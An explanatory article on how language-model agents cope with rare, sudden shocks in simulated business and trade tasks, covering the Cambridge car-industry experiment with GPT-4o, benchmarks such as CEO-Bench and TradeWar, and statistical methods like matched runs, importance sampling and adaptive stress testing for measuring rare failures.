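# How language models handle rare, sudden shocks in sequential decision tasks

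## What counts as a shock, and why average scores can hide failure

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software lets it read a description of a situation, choose an action, see the result and choose again. That software, which also supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions, is the *harness*. A *sequential decision task* has many steps, and earlier choices change what is possible later. Researchers use such tasks to study how language models handle money and risk over time, including when conditions suddenly worsen.

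Running a company is the usual example. In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge's business school had people and the model GPT-4o play a simulation of the American car industry. Players made strategic decisions for each fiscal year of a virtual company, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Heavy spending in one year left less cash for the next, whatever happened then. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that GPT-4o beat the human players on profit and market share but faltered when unpredictable disruptions came, and was dismissed early. In a shorter task, from Allen and McDonald's *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), models split a battery maker's research budget between an old technology and a new one over eight periods, with the payoff arriving late.

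*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model a software start-up with $1 million and no customers to run for 500 simulated days. The run ends if cash falls below zero. *Ruin* is a loss of this kind, which makes all later gains impossible. A *buffer* is cash or spare capacity that the agent holds back to survive a bad stretch. A *shock* is a sudden, low-probability change in conditions that the agent did not cause, so a company that fails because the agent set bad prices has not experienced a shock.

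An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model. The harness in *CEO-Bench* clears the record of past actions at the start of every simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Information about an earlier bad month is therefore available to the agent only if it wrote it down or looks it up in the company's records. When Chen and colleagues ran two of the strongest models in the commercial coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse.

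A *seed* is the number that fixes a simulation's random events so that a run can be repeated. Chen and colleagues ran every model three times on the same seed, 42. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that all the runs faced mostly the same random events. If those events included no severe shock, the results cannot show how any model would handle one.

### Four events that share a name

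People call all sorts of bad surprises "black swans", a term whose modern use comes from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he gives such an event three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to it, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards explain it as though they could have predicted it. He adds in a footnote that it is "not an objective phenomenon". The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Someone who designs a simulation is in the perpetrators' position, because they know, for example, that the crash comes in round 14. A shock should therefore be judged by what the agent could have known, and people use "black swan" for at least four kinds of event that differ in this respect.

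One kind of shock is a rare but known risk. The agent can learn beforehand that the event is possible and roughly how likely it is, as a homeowner can with fire. Taleb calls events that one can partly take into account "gray swans", and he includes stock-market crashes among them. An agent that knows a slump happens in about one year out of fifty can work out how much cash to hold.

Another kind of shock is an event that the agent could not have foreseen because none of its information pointed to it. The agent is not at fault for a wrong forecast in this case, and only a general-purpose buffer helps. Taleb's advice to work on robustness to errors instead of better predictions applies here. A tester who hides such an event completely and then marks the agent down for not predicting it is measuring luck. Hiding the date of a shock is milder than hiding its possibility, though. *CEO Arena* (Yan,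 Huo and colleagues, 2026) hid future shocks from eight models running rival firms in a market simulation, but any model running a firm can be expected to know that demand sometimes collapses.

The other two meanings concern what happens afterwards. A one-off bad draw doesn't change how the environment behaves in the future, while a *regime change* is a lasting shift in that behavior. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates a regime change with a fictional stock whose price fluctuates around $10, then starts to fluctuate around $20, perhaps because of a court ruling. A trader who sees only the daily prices cannot tell on the first day at $20 whether the jump is a one-off or will last.

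An agent should change its strategy little after a one-off surprise, but a lot after a surprise that signals a lasting change. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) showed this with human players who placed a shield to block shots from a hidden cannon. In one condition, the cannon's aim drifted slowly and an occasional shot could land anywhere. In the other, the aim stayed fixed and then jumped to a new spot. After a very surprising shot, players should barely move the shield in the first condition but move it a long way in the second. They broadly did this, learning less from surprising shots in the first condition and more in the second. An agent that ignores a shock is therefore not always making a mistake, and one that overhauls its strategy after every bad week is not usefully adaptable.

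These categories overlap, since a recession can be both a known risk and a regime change. The economist Danielsson describes financial crises this way in *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem*. Banks pursue profit on roughly 999 days in a thousand, but on the remaining day they pursue survival, hoard cash and stop lending. Models fitted to the 999 ordinary days contain almost no information about the crisis day, and the calm period after a crisis differs from the one before it.

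### Unlike the training data, or unlike the task so far

Machine-learning researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the situations a model was trained on or has encountered so far in its task. The idea is fairly clear for a system trained to recognise animals from a fixed set of photographs. It is less clear for language, partly because nobody has a good statistical model of what natural language contains, as *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes. A large language model's training data includes many accounts of the 1929 and 2008 crashes, so it is unclear in what sense a crash could be new to it.

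Developers train language models in stages, first on a vast body of text and later on examples of following instructions and on people's preferences between answers. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. A model that fails on an oddly worded coding request, for instance, may know the programming well but lack practice with requests in that form.

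The same reasoning applies to crashes. A model may be able to write a decent essay on bank runs but have little or no practice at running a firm through one. Within the task, forty quiet quarters also lead it to expect a quiet forty-first. The crash is then out-of-distribution as an experience even if the model knows the topic, so a failure there need not mean that it lacked the facts. This is hard to establish from outside because developers often disclose little of their training data, so a tester cannot be sure what a model has seen. Failures of this kind also tend to be silent, as Wang and colleagues stress, because the model keeps producing a fluent, confident plan. Allen and McDonald addressed part of the problem by masking the identifying details of their battery simulation, so that a model would meet it as if for the first time.

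### Two agents, one average

Suppose two agents each run a company for 20 rounds, with a 2% chance of a shock in every round. Agent A invests all its money, so it grows 10% in a round without a shock and loses everything in a round with one. Agent B keeps a buffer, which limits its growth to 6% a round, but it grows by that much even when a shock hits.

A survives all 20 rounds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. When it does, it ends with 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times its starting money. In the other third of runs it ends with nothing, so its mean result is 0.67 × 6.7, or about 4.5 times the starting amount. B ends every run with 1.06²⁰ ≈ 3.2 times the starting amount.

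| After 20 rounds | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ruin | 33% | 0% |
| Money if it survives | 6.7 times the start | 3.2 times the start |
| Mean over all runs | 4.5 times the start | 3.2 times the start |
| Median run | 6.7 times the start | 3.2 times the start |

A leaderboard that ranks by mean score puts A first. Through round 34, the median favors A even more, because most runs have not yet had a shock. From round 35, A's chance of survival is below half, so its median is zero. Its mean still grows by a factor of 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078 a round, against 1.06 for B, so its lead keeps widening. After 100 rounds, A's mean is more than five times B's, although 87% of A's runs have ended in ruin. B has the higher mean only if the chance of a shock exceeds about 3.6% a round.

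Small samples make the problem worse. If a tester gives A three independent runs, there is a 30% chance that none contains a shock, in which case A looks perfectly safe and twice as good as B.

A is still the better choice for an investor who spreads money over hundreds of such companies, each with its own independent shocks, because that investor would earn close to the mean. But the owner of a single company gets only one outcome, and spreading the money does not help if the shock is a market crash that hits every company at once. Danielsson cites the economist A. D. Roy's 1952 rule of maximising profit on condition of not going bankrupt, under which B is clearly better.

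In actual results, average scores and survival also diverge, though less sharply. In *CEO Arena*, Yan and colleagues scored each firm by its final cash and stock minus its starting value, over 24 runs per agent. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked above Gemini 3.8 Flash, with an average loss of about $114,500 compared with about $119,800, but one of DeepSeek's firms went bankrupt and none of Gemini's did. A single bankruptcy is weak evidence. The gap is wider in *CEO-Bench*, where GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with $11.3 million, second only to Claude Fable 5, while its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it also never got back to its starting $1 million. High returns do not require a high risk of bankruptcy, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest mean score in *CEO Arena* and never went bankrupt. Neither benchmark isolates the response to a shock, because rivals,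 drifting demand and the agent's own spending can also bankrupt a firm.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case against relying on mean success rates, which count a formatting slip and a deleted database as the same failure. It leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. Measures such as drawdown, the fall from a peak to the following low, show some of what the mean hides.

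### When nothing in the world has changed

In the two-agent example, the environment never changes, and the chance of a shock is 2% in every round. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can also arise in an unchanging environment, when people misperceive how likely an event is and how large the loss will be. They consider the common view, that black swans come from unpredictable, shifting environments, incomplete.

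They set this out in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a sequential decision task. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. The process is stationary if these probabilities and rewards stay the same over time. In a stationary process, a state and action together count as a black swan if their true probability is small but above zero while the person perceives it as zero, and their true reward is far below what the person perceives.

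Lee and colleagues' theorems give a reason to study long tasks in particular. With a single decision, or with only two possible states, distorted perception leaves the best policy unchanged. But with three states and two steps, an agent that misperceives probabilities can choose the wrong policy even when it perceives rewards correctly. More experience does not remove the problem, because the agent's estimates converge on the values of the world as it perceives it. The remaining gap between those estimates and the true values has a lower bound, which rises with the distortion of rewards and with the minimum probability of the misperceived events.

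Lee and colleagues' examples are weaker than their mathematics. They cite Lehman Brothers, which failed within 72 hours although, they say, only investors' perception of the firm changed. But a bank depends on its creditors' willingness to lend, so that change in perception was itself a change in Lehman's environment. They also cite people who pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of only 10. Those people give a rare loss too much weight, whereas the definition of a black swan requires that they give it none. The distinction between the two accounts also depends partly on the time window, since Lee and colleagues prove that any black swan counts as the stationary kind over some interval, which may be as short as a single step.

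The position paper *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) goes further and argues that black swans are inevitable even in simple decision processes, provided they have several steps and rare transitions. This argument also depends on the agent being unwilling or unable to weight the rare event properly. Only experiments can show whether language models have this failing.

Agent A may hold no buffer because it treats the 2% chance of a shock as zero, or because it estimates that chance correctly but aims to maximize its average score. Its actions are the same in both cases, so a tester also has to ask for a forecast to tell them apart.

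### Where an agent can fail

Handling a shock can be divided into four stages. *Forecasting* means giving the event a sensible probability before it comes. *Preparing* means building a buffer while times are good, which looks wasteful in every round without a shock. An agent can also prepare too much. Lee and colleagues point out that methods which guard against the worst case tend to avoid all risky activity. *Noticing* means recognising from the first bad results that conditions have changed, and judging whether the change will last. *Acting* means doing what the situation calls for while it can still help.

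A decision-maker can fail at one stage and still succeed at another. When nobody could have foreseen an event, only the other three stages are possible. Danielsson describes a human failure at the last stage. When the investment firm Archegos could not meet its margin calls, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost at once and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse also knew of the trouble, but they held long meetings and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion respectively.

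A final bankruptcy does not show which stage went wrong, so a tester needs evidence from earlier in the run. To get it, Chen and colleagues had agents submit a four-week-ahead cash forecast every simulated week.

Experiments also show directly that language models can know something and not act on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma2 27B, a fairly small and now old model, on a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. The model had to work out a standard rule that favours options it has seldom tried, and then follow it. Its rationales were correct 89% of the time, but it often failed to make the matching choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in simple grid worlds in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They questioned the agents and probed their internal representations, which often revealed information about the situation more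 reliably than the agents' behaviour did. Neither experiment contains a shock, and Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify the cause of any single failure. Still, the results suggest that an agent that does badly in a crash may have recognised the crash.

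## The 2024 car-company simulation in which GPT-4o was dismissed early

The Cambridge car-industry simulation brought wide public attention to how AI handles sudden shocks. Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir, Shahzad Ansari and Amal Zahra described it in "AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in September 2024. News sites reported that GPT-4o achieved strong business results but was dismissed early.

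### From teaching game to experiment

The game was originally a teaching tool. Mudassir told the podcaster A.J. Lawrence that he and two other professors began building it in 2021 because they were losing their students' attention to TikTok and video games. The player takes the role of someone like Elon Musk in a simulation of the American car industry that follows Tesla's rise. The simulation has no rigid script, so the industry can electrify sooner or later than it really did. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, it uses real data on past prices, car sales and wider economic trends, including the disruption from Covid-19.

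The idea for the experiment came from a study in which researchers at Stanford, Northwestern and Georgia Tech had language models make decisions for states in a crisis. Mudassir recalls that the simulated world ended in nuclear war six times out of ten. He agreed that this was bad, but objected that nobody had checked what people would do in the same situation. His firm, Strategize.inc, already had records of people playing the car game, so he could compare GPT-4o with them.

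The experiment ran from February to July 2024 and involved 344 people. According to heise online, they were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. Each yearly round offered more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions. Players had to keep their jobs as long as possible and maximize the company's market capitalization, the total value of its shares. A virtual board set the performance indicators and could fire players. The researchers then compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best managers.

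### Higher profits and an earlier dismissal

GPT-4o did better than these four people on almost every measure, including profit, pricing and inventory management. It was especially good at designing cars, a task with about 250,000 possible combinations. In Entrepreneur's *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment*, Mudassir says this is because people let their own taste in cars influence the design, whereas the model only had to work out what customers wanted.

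Mudassir told Lawrence in conversation that the difference in profit between GPT-4o and the very best humans was 900% or 1,200%. If those figures are right, GPT-4o made ten to thirteen times as much profit. He said he was leaving aside the model's high tolerance for risk, but profit and risk are hard to separate because a player who takes more risk will usually earn more until something goes wrong.

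Conditions then changed because the designers had programmed in unexpected events, such as a market slump during the coronavirus pandemic. According to TechSpot, the best human players coped better than GPT-4o with unpredictable shifts in customer demand, collapsing prices and strained supply chains. The board fired GPT-4o sooner than any of the students, according to heise online.

The bank managers also pursued aggressive short-term growth, and the board fired them sooner than the students. According to TechSpot, the managers still lasted longer than GPT-4o.

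### What the researchers think went wrong

The researchers blame GPT-4o's strategy. After its early successes, it kept maximizing growth and profitability until the slump led to its dismissal. The best students grew their companies more carefully and gave more weight to adaptability.

Buying parts on short contracts can protect a carmaker in a slump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells 100,000 cars a year at $25,000 each. If it signs a long contract for all its parts, each car costs $20,000 to make, and it earns $500 million a year. If it buys parts on short contracts as orders come in, each car costs $22,000, and it earns $300 million. Then a slump halves sales and pushes the price down to $20,000. With the long contract, the company has still paid for 100,000 cars, so it loses $1 billion. With short contracts, it makes only 50,000 cars and loses $100 million.

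A large stock of unsold cars does the same kind of damage as a long contract, since the company has already spent the money and the cars are now worth less. Flexible contracts and low inventory therefore work as a buffer, though neither appears in the accounts as cash. They matter more in a game with yearly rounds, because a player who decides once a year cannot change course halfway through the slump, so the damage in the first bad year depends on commitments already made.

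In this example, the company with the long contract earns a total of $3.5 billion over nine good years and one slump, while the other earns $2.6 billion. The aggressive strategy is better as long as the company and its chief executive survive the slump. Whether it was a mistake in the Cambridge game therefore depends on how harshly the board treated a bad year.

Mudassir has also given explanations that don't quite match this one. He told Business Insider, in an article Entrepreneur republished, that GPT-4o "did not have enough information on how to react in time", and compared it to a chief executive facing Covid for the first time. On that account, the model failed to notice the change or to act on it. But he told Lawrence that the model took high risks even when told that the situation was real, which would be a failure to prepare. McConnell (2025), in *Hamza Mudassir on AI outperforming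 CEOs and creating exec digital twins*, similarly summarizes a later interview as saying that the model became overconfident and "bet the house".

Lack of information is the less convincing explanation. GPT-4o's training data included a lot of writing about the pandemic and its effect on car sales, even if nothing earlier in the game had prepared the model for a slump. As far as anyone has reported, the students who kept some spare capacity had no forecast of the slump either. Settling the question would require GPT-4o's plans from the year before the slump as well as its decisions from the year after, because if it was already overcommitted, good decisions afterwards might not have saved it.

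### How much four human players can show

The researchers compared GPT-4o with four people they had picked for doing well, which matters a lot when the outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose 100 students play, and each has a 10% chance of surviving the slump. At least two will almost certainly survive, and if the ranking takes survival into account, they will be among the "best" students. With the same 10% chance, GPT-4o would fail a single run 90% of the time. It would then look much worse than the top students even if it was no worse than the average one.

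The objection is much weaker if the board fired GPT-4o before every student, not only before the top two. If the model were just as good as 100 students, it would come last by chance only about 1% of the time. Heise online wrote that the AI was fired faster than "any of the student participants", which could mean either every student or only the top two. Neither heise online nor Cambridge Judge Business School reports how many rounds each player lasted or how many times GPT-4o played, and an early dismissal in one game would be much weaker evidence than early dismissals in twenty.

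Practice may also have helped the students. According to McConnell's summary, they kept pushing and innovating, while executives often stopped playing to avoid risking their reputations. If "stopped playing" means that people could play the game repeatedly, some students may have known from an earlier attempt that a slump was coming, whereas it surprised GPT-4o. The summary also weakens the comparison with the executives, because a group that tends to quit early gives little evidence about how experienced managers handle a long crisis. The two best executives may simply have been the ones who cared least about looking foolish.

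The board's rules also make the dismissal hard to interpret. If one company grows from $100 million to $1 billion and then loses half its value, and another grows from $100 million to $200 million and then loses a fifth, the first is still worth about three times as much as the second. A board that looks at the change since last year would fire the first chief executive, while a board that looks at current value would fire the second. Given the profits that Mudassir describes, GPT-4o's company could have been the more valuable one even after the slump. Its dismissal would still be a failure, because players had to keep the job, but only a failure to satisfy this particular board, and it might not resemble a bankruptcy.

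The pandemic may not have caused the dismissal, since a company that expands too fast can run into trouble in an ordinary year. Checking this would take matched runs, identical except that only one includes the pandemic, to see whether the board also fires GPT-4o early without it. None of the accounts of the experiment mentions such runs.

Finally, the researchers were testing a model in their own company's product. Strategize.inc designed the game, Mudassir founded the company and Zahra works there as an AI researcher. Mudassir told Lawrence that his partners in the company are Cambridge's Pro-Vice-Chancellor, who is Munir, and the head of the business school's strategy department, who seems to be Ansari. The company sells AI tools for business strategy, and Mudassir says that several kinds of companies approached it after the article came out. The article concludes that AI can greatly improve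 planning but cannot do a chief executive's whole job, which suits a company that sells such tools to chief executives. Because of these interests, outsiders would need the rules of the game, the instructions given to GPT-4o and the record of its decisions before they could rely on the result, though the interests don't make it false.

### Language models or aggressive growth?

The bank managers' results are the best reason to doubt that the experiment found a weakness specific to language models. The managers grew aggressively and lost their jobs early, while the students who grew cautiously kept theirs longer. On this evidence, a player's strategy predicts the outcome at least as well as whether the player was a person or a machine. According to TechSpot, the managers outlasted GPT-4o. That could mean the model had some further weakness, but it could equally mean that GPT-4o followed the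 same strategy more thoroughly.

GPT-4o did choose that strategy, though, and a company that put it in charge would have suffered the consequences. But other experiments suggest that language models don't always act this aggressively. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) had language models set reserve prices in auctions, the lowest prices the seller will accept. A high reserve price is risky because the item may not sell. The models set higher prices when told to seek risk, but telling them to avoid risk made little difference, which suggests that they were already cautious by default. However, setting one price is much simpler than running a company for years, and it doesn't include the run of early successes that the Cambridge researchers blame for GPT-4o's behavior.

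Results from simulated companies also vary. In the start-up simulation by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 mostly responded to setbacks by cutting costs and saving cash, as The Decoder reports. It survived to the end without making a profit, which is nearly the opposite of what GPT-4o did. Mudassir told Lawrence that his company can now control the appetite for risk "quite well", though he gave no figures. If he is right, the instructions and the rest of the harness strongly influence this behavior, and the 2024 result describes GPT-4o in one setup.

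Later company simulations have some of the controls that the Cambridge experiment lacked. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated lender for 132 months, long enough to include recessions. It averaged five runs for each model and included a human baseline. In another simulation, Yan and colleagues included Rule CEO, a program that follows a fixed policy and uses no language model. It placed fourth of nine and never went bankrupt in 24 runs, although it lost about $47,000 on average.

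Running two such programs in the Cambridge game, one written to grow as fast as possible and the other to grow cautiously, would have largely answered the question. If the board had fired the fast-growing program as early as it fired GPT-4o, the strategy alone would be enough to explain the dismissal. If that program had lasted much longer, the researchers would have had good evidence that GPT-4o also handled the slump badly.

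## Measuring failure under rare shocks

Suppose a shock has a 0.1% chance of happening at each step of a 100-step task. The probability that a run has no shock is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so only about 9.5% of runs contain one. Three independent runs contain none about 74% of the time. A tester needs 30 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one shock, and about 210 runs to see 20. Even 20 shocks would give only a rough estimate of how often the agent survives them.

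Few testers can run a long task that many times. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a Nepali town with 100 language-model agents. They planned 30 seeds for each condition but used nine so that each run could be longer. Users run agents far more often than testers do. If 10,000 companies each used an agent for 100 steps, about 950 of them would meet a shock. Testers therefore have to create shocks deliberately and then work out what the results imply when shocks are rare.

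### Matched runs

The simplest method is to run the same simulation twice on the same seed and add the shock to only one of the two runs. The difference in final value is what the shock cost the agent:

Loss(agent, seed) = final value without the shock − final value with the shock

Some of this loss would hit anyone, so the tester also runs a fixed baseline policy, such as a program that always keeps 20% of its money in cash. The agent's excess loss is then:

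Excess loss = average over seeds of [Loss(agent, seed) − Loss(baseline, seed)]

Suppose an agent's company ends with $10 million without the shock and $4 million with it, while the baseline's ends with $6 million and $3 million. The agent loses $6 million and the baseline loses $3 million, so the agent's excess loss is $3 million, even though it still finishes $1 million ahead after the shock. Conversely, an agent that never earns anything has little to lose, so it scores well on excess loss. Testers should therefore report the final values as well.

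Matching also removes a lot of noise. If final values have variance σ² in both conditions and correlation ρ between paired runs, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, this is a tenth of the variance with unmatched runs, so the tester needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision. Regmi and colleagues used the same seeds in every condition for this reason. When they swapped one language model for another, all nine pairs differed in the same direction on every outcome they measured. This gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.0039, the lowest possible with nine pairs.

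Using the same seed does not always produce the same events. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from a single sequence, so if an agent places an extra order that uses up a number, every later event changes. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a simulated stock market by tying each random number to a particular step and participant, so the agent's actions cannot change later random inputs.

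The language model also adds randomness because it can give different answers to the same prompt, so two runs may diverge before the shock arrives. Researchers can address this by running each pair several times, or by saving the simulation just before the shock and continuing from two copies. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses this kind of split to study recovery from out-of-date or missing information. One copy of the agent carries on, while the other fetches the current information or reconsiders its plan. Comparing the two shows when recovery helps and when it does harm.

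Testers can also use saved states to separate how well an agent prepared for a crash from how well it responded. If the agent and the baseline start with the same company just before the crash, with the same cash and contracts, any difference in their losses comes from what they do next. If each enters the crash with the company it built, the difference also reflects how well they prepared. The Cambridge researchers could have used the first test to check whether GPT-4o reacted badly to the slump or was already overcommitted.

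*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town in which the operator can stage sudden scarcity or infrastructure failure. However, its 15-day study varied only the models that controlled the residents, so the large differences between towns do not measure responses to a shock. The operator would also have to switch off the town's live news and weather to get matched runs.

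### Running every option

*CrashGym* also runs every option that the agent could have chosen. A large sale is about to hit the market, and the agent must either force a heavily indebted trader to sell half its holdings before the crash or post a standing offer to buy. The better remedy varies because forced sales by indebted traders deepen the crash in some markets, while a shortage of buyers deepens it in others.

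The simulator runs both remedies on the same eight seeds and computes the agent's *regret*, which is how much worse its choice did than the better one. Historical data cannot provide this, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. The regret is exact for those eight seeds but only an estimate for the market in general.

Lu and colleagues used this to test whether agents choose better after experimenting on a copy of the market with different random events. GPT-5.6 Luna made 48 decisions in 24 new markets. Experiments cut its average regret from 8.9 to 3.8, and it picked the better remedy 37 times instead of 30. The evidence is modest, with a two-sided p-value of 0.075 in one check. When Luna instead received irrelevant results from another market, its average regret was 6.5, which was not clearly different statistically from its regret with real results. Some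 of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing what crashes look like in general.

Luna probably did not use all the evidence it had. In an earlier set of markets, a simple rule of choosing the remedy that did better in the experiments was right 46 or 47 times out of 48, although it used fuller results than the models had. *CrashGym* tests a single decision about preparing for a crash. Every market crashes and the agent acts only once, so it does not test whether the agent can forecast or notice a crash.

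### Two shocks in TradeWar

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) uses matched conditions in a longer task. Six simulated countries trade for 20 quarters and negotiate tariffs and market access once a year. An index from 0 to 100 combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and whether each country met its import and export targets.

Three agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, faced the shocks. PromptLLM reasons step by step. MemoryLLM can also look up what happened earlier in the run. TACTIC, which Kong and colleagues designed, adds profiles of its opponents, a planning stage and a review of what past agreements delivered.

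One shock, "technology controls", closes a high-technology export route and imposes a prohibitive tariff. The other, "energy crisis", halves the main energy exporter's capacity and also its targets, so that the index doesn't penalize it for failing to ship energy it cannot produce. Each agent controlled three countries at a time. Kong and colleagues ran six seeds per condition and played each seed twice with the sides swapped, so that no agent did well just because it had more favorable countries. They then compared each agent's index with its own index in the matched runs without a shock.

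| Agent | Fall under technology controls | Fall under energy crisis |
|---|---|---|
| TACTIC | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| MemoryLLM | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| PromptLLM | 32.2% | 42.3% |

The model was the same, so the differences come from the harness. TACTIC's harness reduced the damage by roughly 40 to 50% compared with PromptLLM's, while memory alone helped only a little. However, each condition had only twelve runs, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted the agent and the benchmark to each other.

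The experiment also lacks the baseline in the excess-loss formula. Kong and colleagues used a rule-based agent in their calm runs but not in the shock runs, so it is unclear how much of PromptLLM's 42.3% fall a simple policy would also have suffered.

A bigger limitation is that both shocks begin in the first quarter of the first year and last until the end. In the energy crisis, the exporter is never at full capacity, so the agent doesn't have to detect a change or abandon an earlier strategy. The results are useful for showing how well agents cope with a poorer world, but they don't show how well agents cope with a sudden change. Starting the same shock in the ninth quarter, after two years of normal trade, would test that.

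### Oversampling shocks and correcting for it

Matched runs show how much damage a shock does, but not how often an agent will fail in normal use. To estimate that, a tester can make shocks more common than they really are and then correct for it, a method called importance sampling. Each run gets a weight:

Weight = probability of this kind of run in reality ÷ its probability in the test

Suppose that 1% of real runs contain a shock and the tester raises this to 50%. Each run with a shock then gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and each calm run gets 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. In 200 test runs, half of each kind, the agent goes bankrupt in 40 of the shock runs and one of the calm runs. The raw bankruptcy rate is 20.5%, which is far too high. The weighted rate is (40 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) ÷ 200, or 1.39%.

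The 40 bankruptcies in shock runs contribute 0.8 to that sum and the single bankruptcy in a calm run contributes 1.98, so about 70% of the estimate comes from one run. With oversampling, testers can estimate how often the agent survives a shock fairly precisely, with a standard error of about five percentage points here. But it leaves fewer calm runs for measuring ordinary failures, so a tester who wants a good estimate of the overall failure rate may need to add more of them.

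If the tester raises the chance of a shock at every step, a run's weight is the product of the weights for each step. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 1% in a 100-step task gives a run without a shock a weight of (0.999 ÷ 0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5. A run with one shock gets about 0.24, and a run with two gets about 0.024.

Nobody knows the exact rate of market crashes, but the tester can reweight the same runs for different assumed rates. If the true rate were 3%, the agent in the example would go bankrupt in about 2.2% of runs.

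The weights correct only for how often shocks happen, so they work only if the agent behaves as it would in normal use. An agent that carries lessons from one run to the next, as TACTIC can, would soon learn that half of all runs contain a crash. It might then hold much more cash than it would in normal use.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The bankruptcy in the calm run may have a different kind of cause. A crash is a rare *input*, an unusual situation the model faces. But a model can also produce a rare *output* in an ordinary situation, such as ordering 10,000 parts instead of 100. If it does this once in 100,000 decisions, and 1,000 companies each use it for 500 decisions, about five of them will be such orders.

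A tester studies rare inputs by changing the environment, and rare outputs by keeping the situation fixed and sampling the model's answer repeatedly. Repeated sampling soon takes a lot of compute, and the usual estimate of a very rare output's probability is zero because the output never appears in the samples.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to this problem in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, presented at ICML. They studied how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million continuations of one opening sentence, but few or none were at the extremes of reading difficulty.

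Their alternative starts with one continuation, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, with a preference for harder text. Repeating this thousands of times leads to text that the model would almost never write otherwise. The preference multiplies the probability of each text x by a known factor:

p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x) ÷ Z(λ)

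Here p(x) is the model's own probability for the text, φ(x) is its difficulty score, λ sets the direction and strength of the preference, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the factor is known, once Dorman and colleagues have estimated Z(λ) from the samples, they can reweight the samples to reflect the model's normal behavior.

Dorman and colleagues put the improvement over ordinary sampling at a factor of 10⁸ in their conference slides. Both methods used about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. The estimates are still rough at the extremes, where doubling the sampling length sometimes changed them by nearly 100%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which tests another method, reports similar noise. One setting gave an estimate of 1.1 in 10,000 with a spread of 2.3 in 10,000.

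Neither work tests an agent in a crash. Extending the method to a simulated company would take a lot of computation, because each run contains many model calls. It would also require a measure that changes gradually, as Dorman and colleagues point out. A company either goes bankrupt or does not, so a tester might guide the search with the company's lowest cash balance instead.

The two kinds of rarity can also combine. A model might make a disastrous choice in 0.01% of calm months but in 5% of crash months. One run through a crash would probably miss the bad choice, so testers need to repeat each shock several times even when the environment stays the same.

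### Searching for the shocks that cause failure

Oversampling still relies on chance to produce the particular shock that an agent handles badly, whereas *adaptive stress testing* searches for it. Researchers were using the method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems by 2015, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) sets out the general framework and applies it to a prototype of such a system. An adversary program controls the random events in the simulation and learns which ones bring the aircraft close to a collision. It looks for the most likely sequence of events that leads to failure, since a very unlikely one would matter less.

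Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues adapted this to language models that drive a simulated car, in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025). They froze the traffic at one moment and let the adversary change what the model read about it. The adversary could hide a sensor, add noise, reorder the details, remove worked examples or change the instructions. These choices allow 240 prompts. Testing each prompt five times in each of 20 traffic scenes takes 24,000 model calls and can cost over $100.

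The adversary makes one change at a time and collects five answers from the model after each. It earns a reward if the answers become more inconsistent or, in another version, if they lead to worse driving. A tree search spends more time on combinations of changes that earned high rewards.

Whether the search covered about a quarter of the prompts or nearly all of them, the models gave more than two different answers to about 45% of those searched. This figure alone doesn't show that the search is better than random selection, because a random quarter of the prompts would also average about 45%. The rate differed much more between models, at about 60% for Llama 3.2 3B and 24% for Qwen 3.0 8B, both small, old models.

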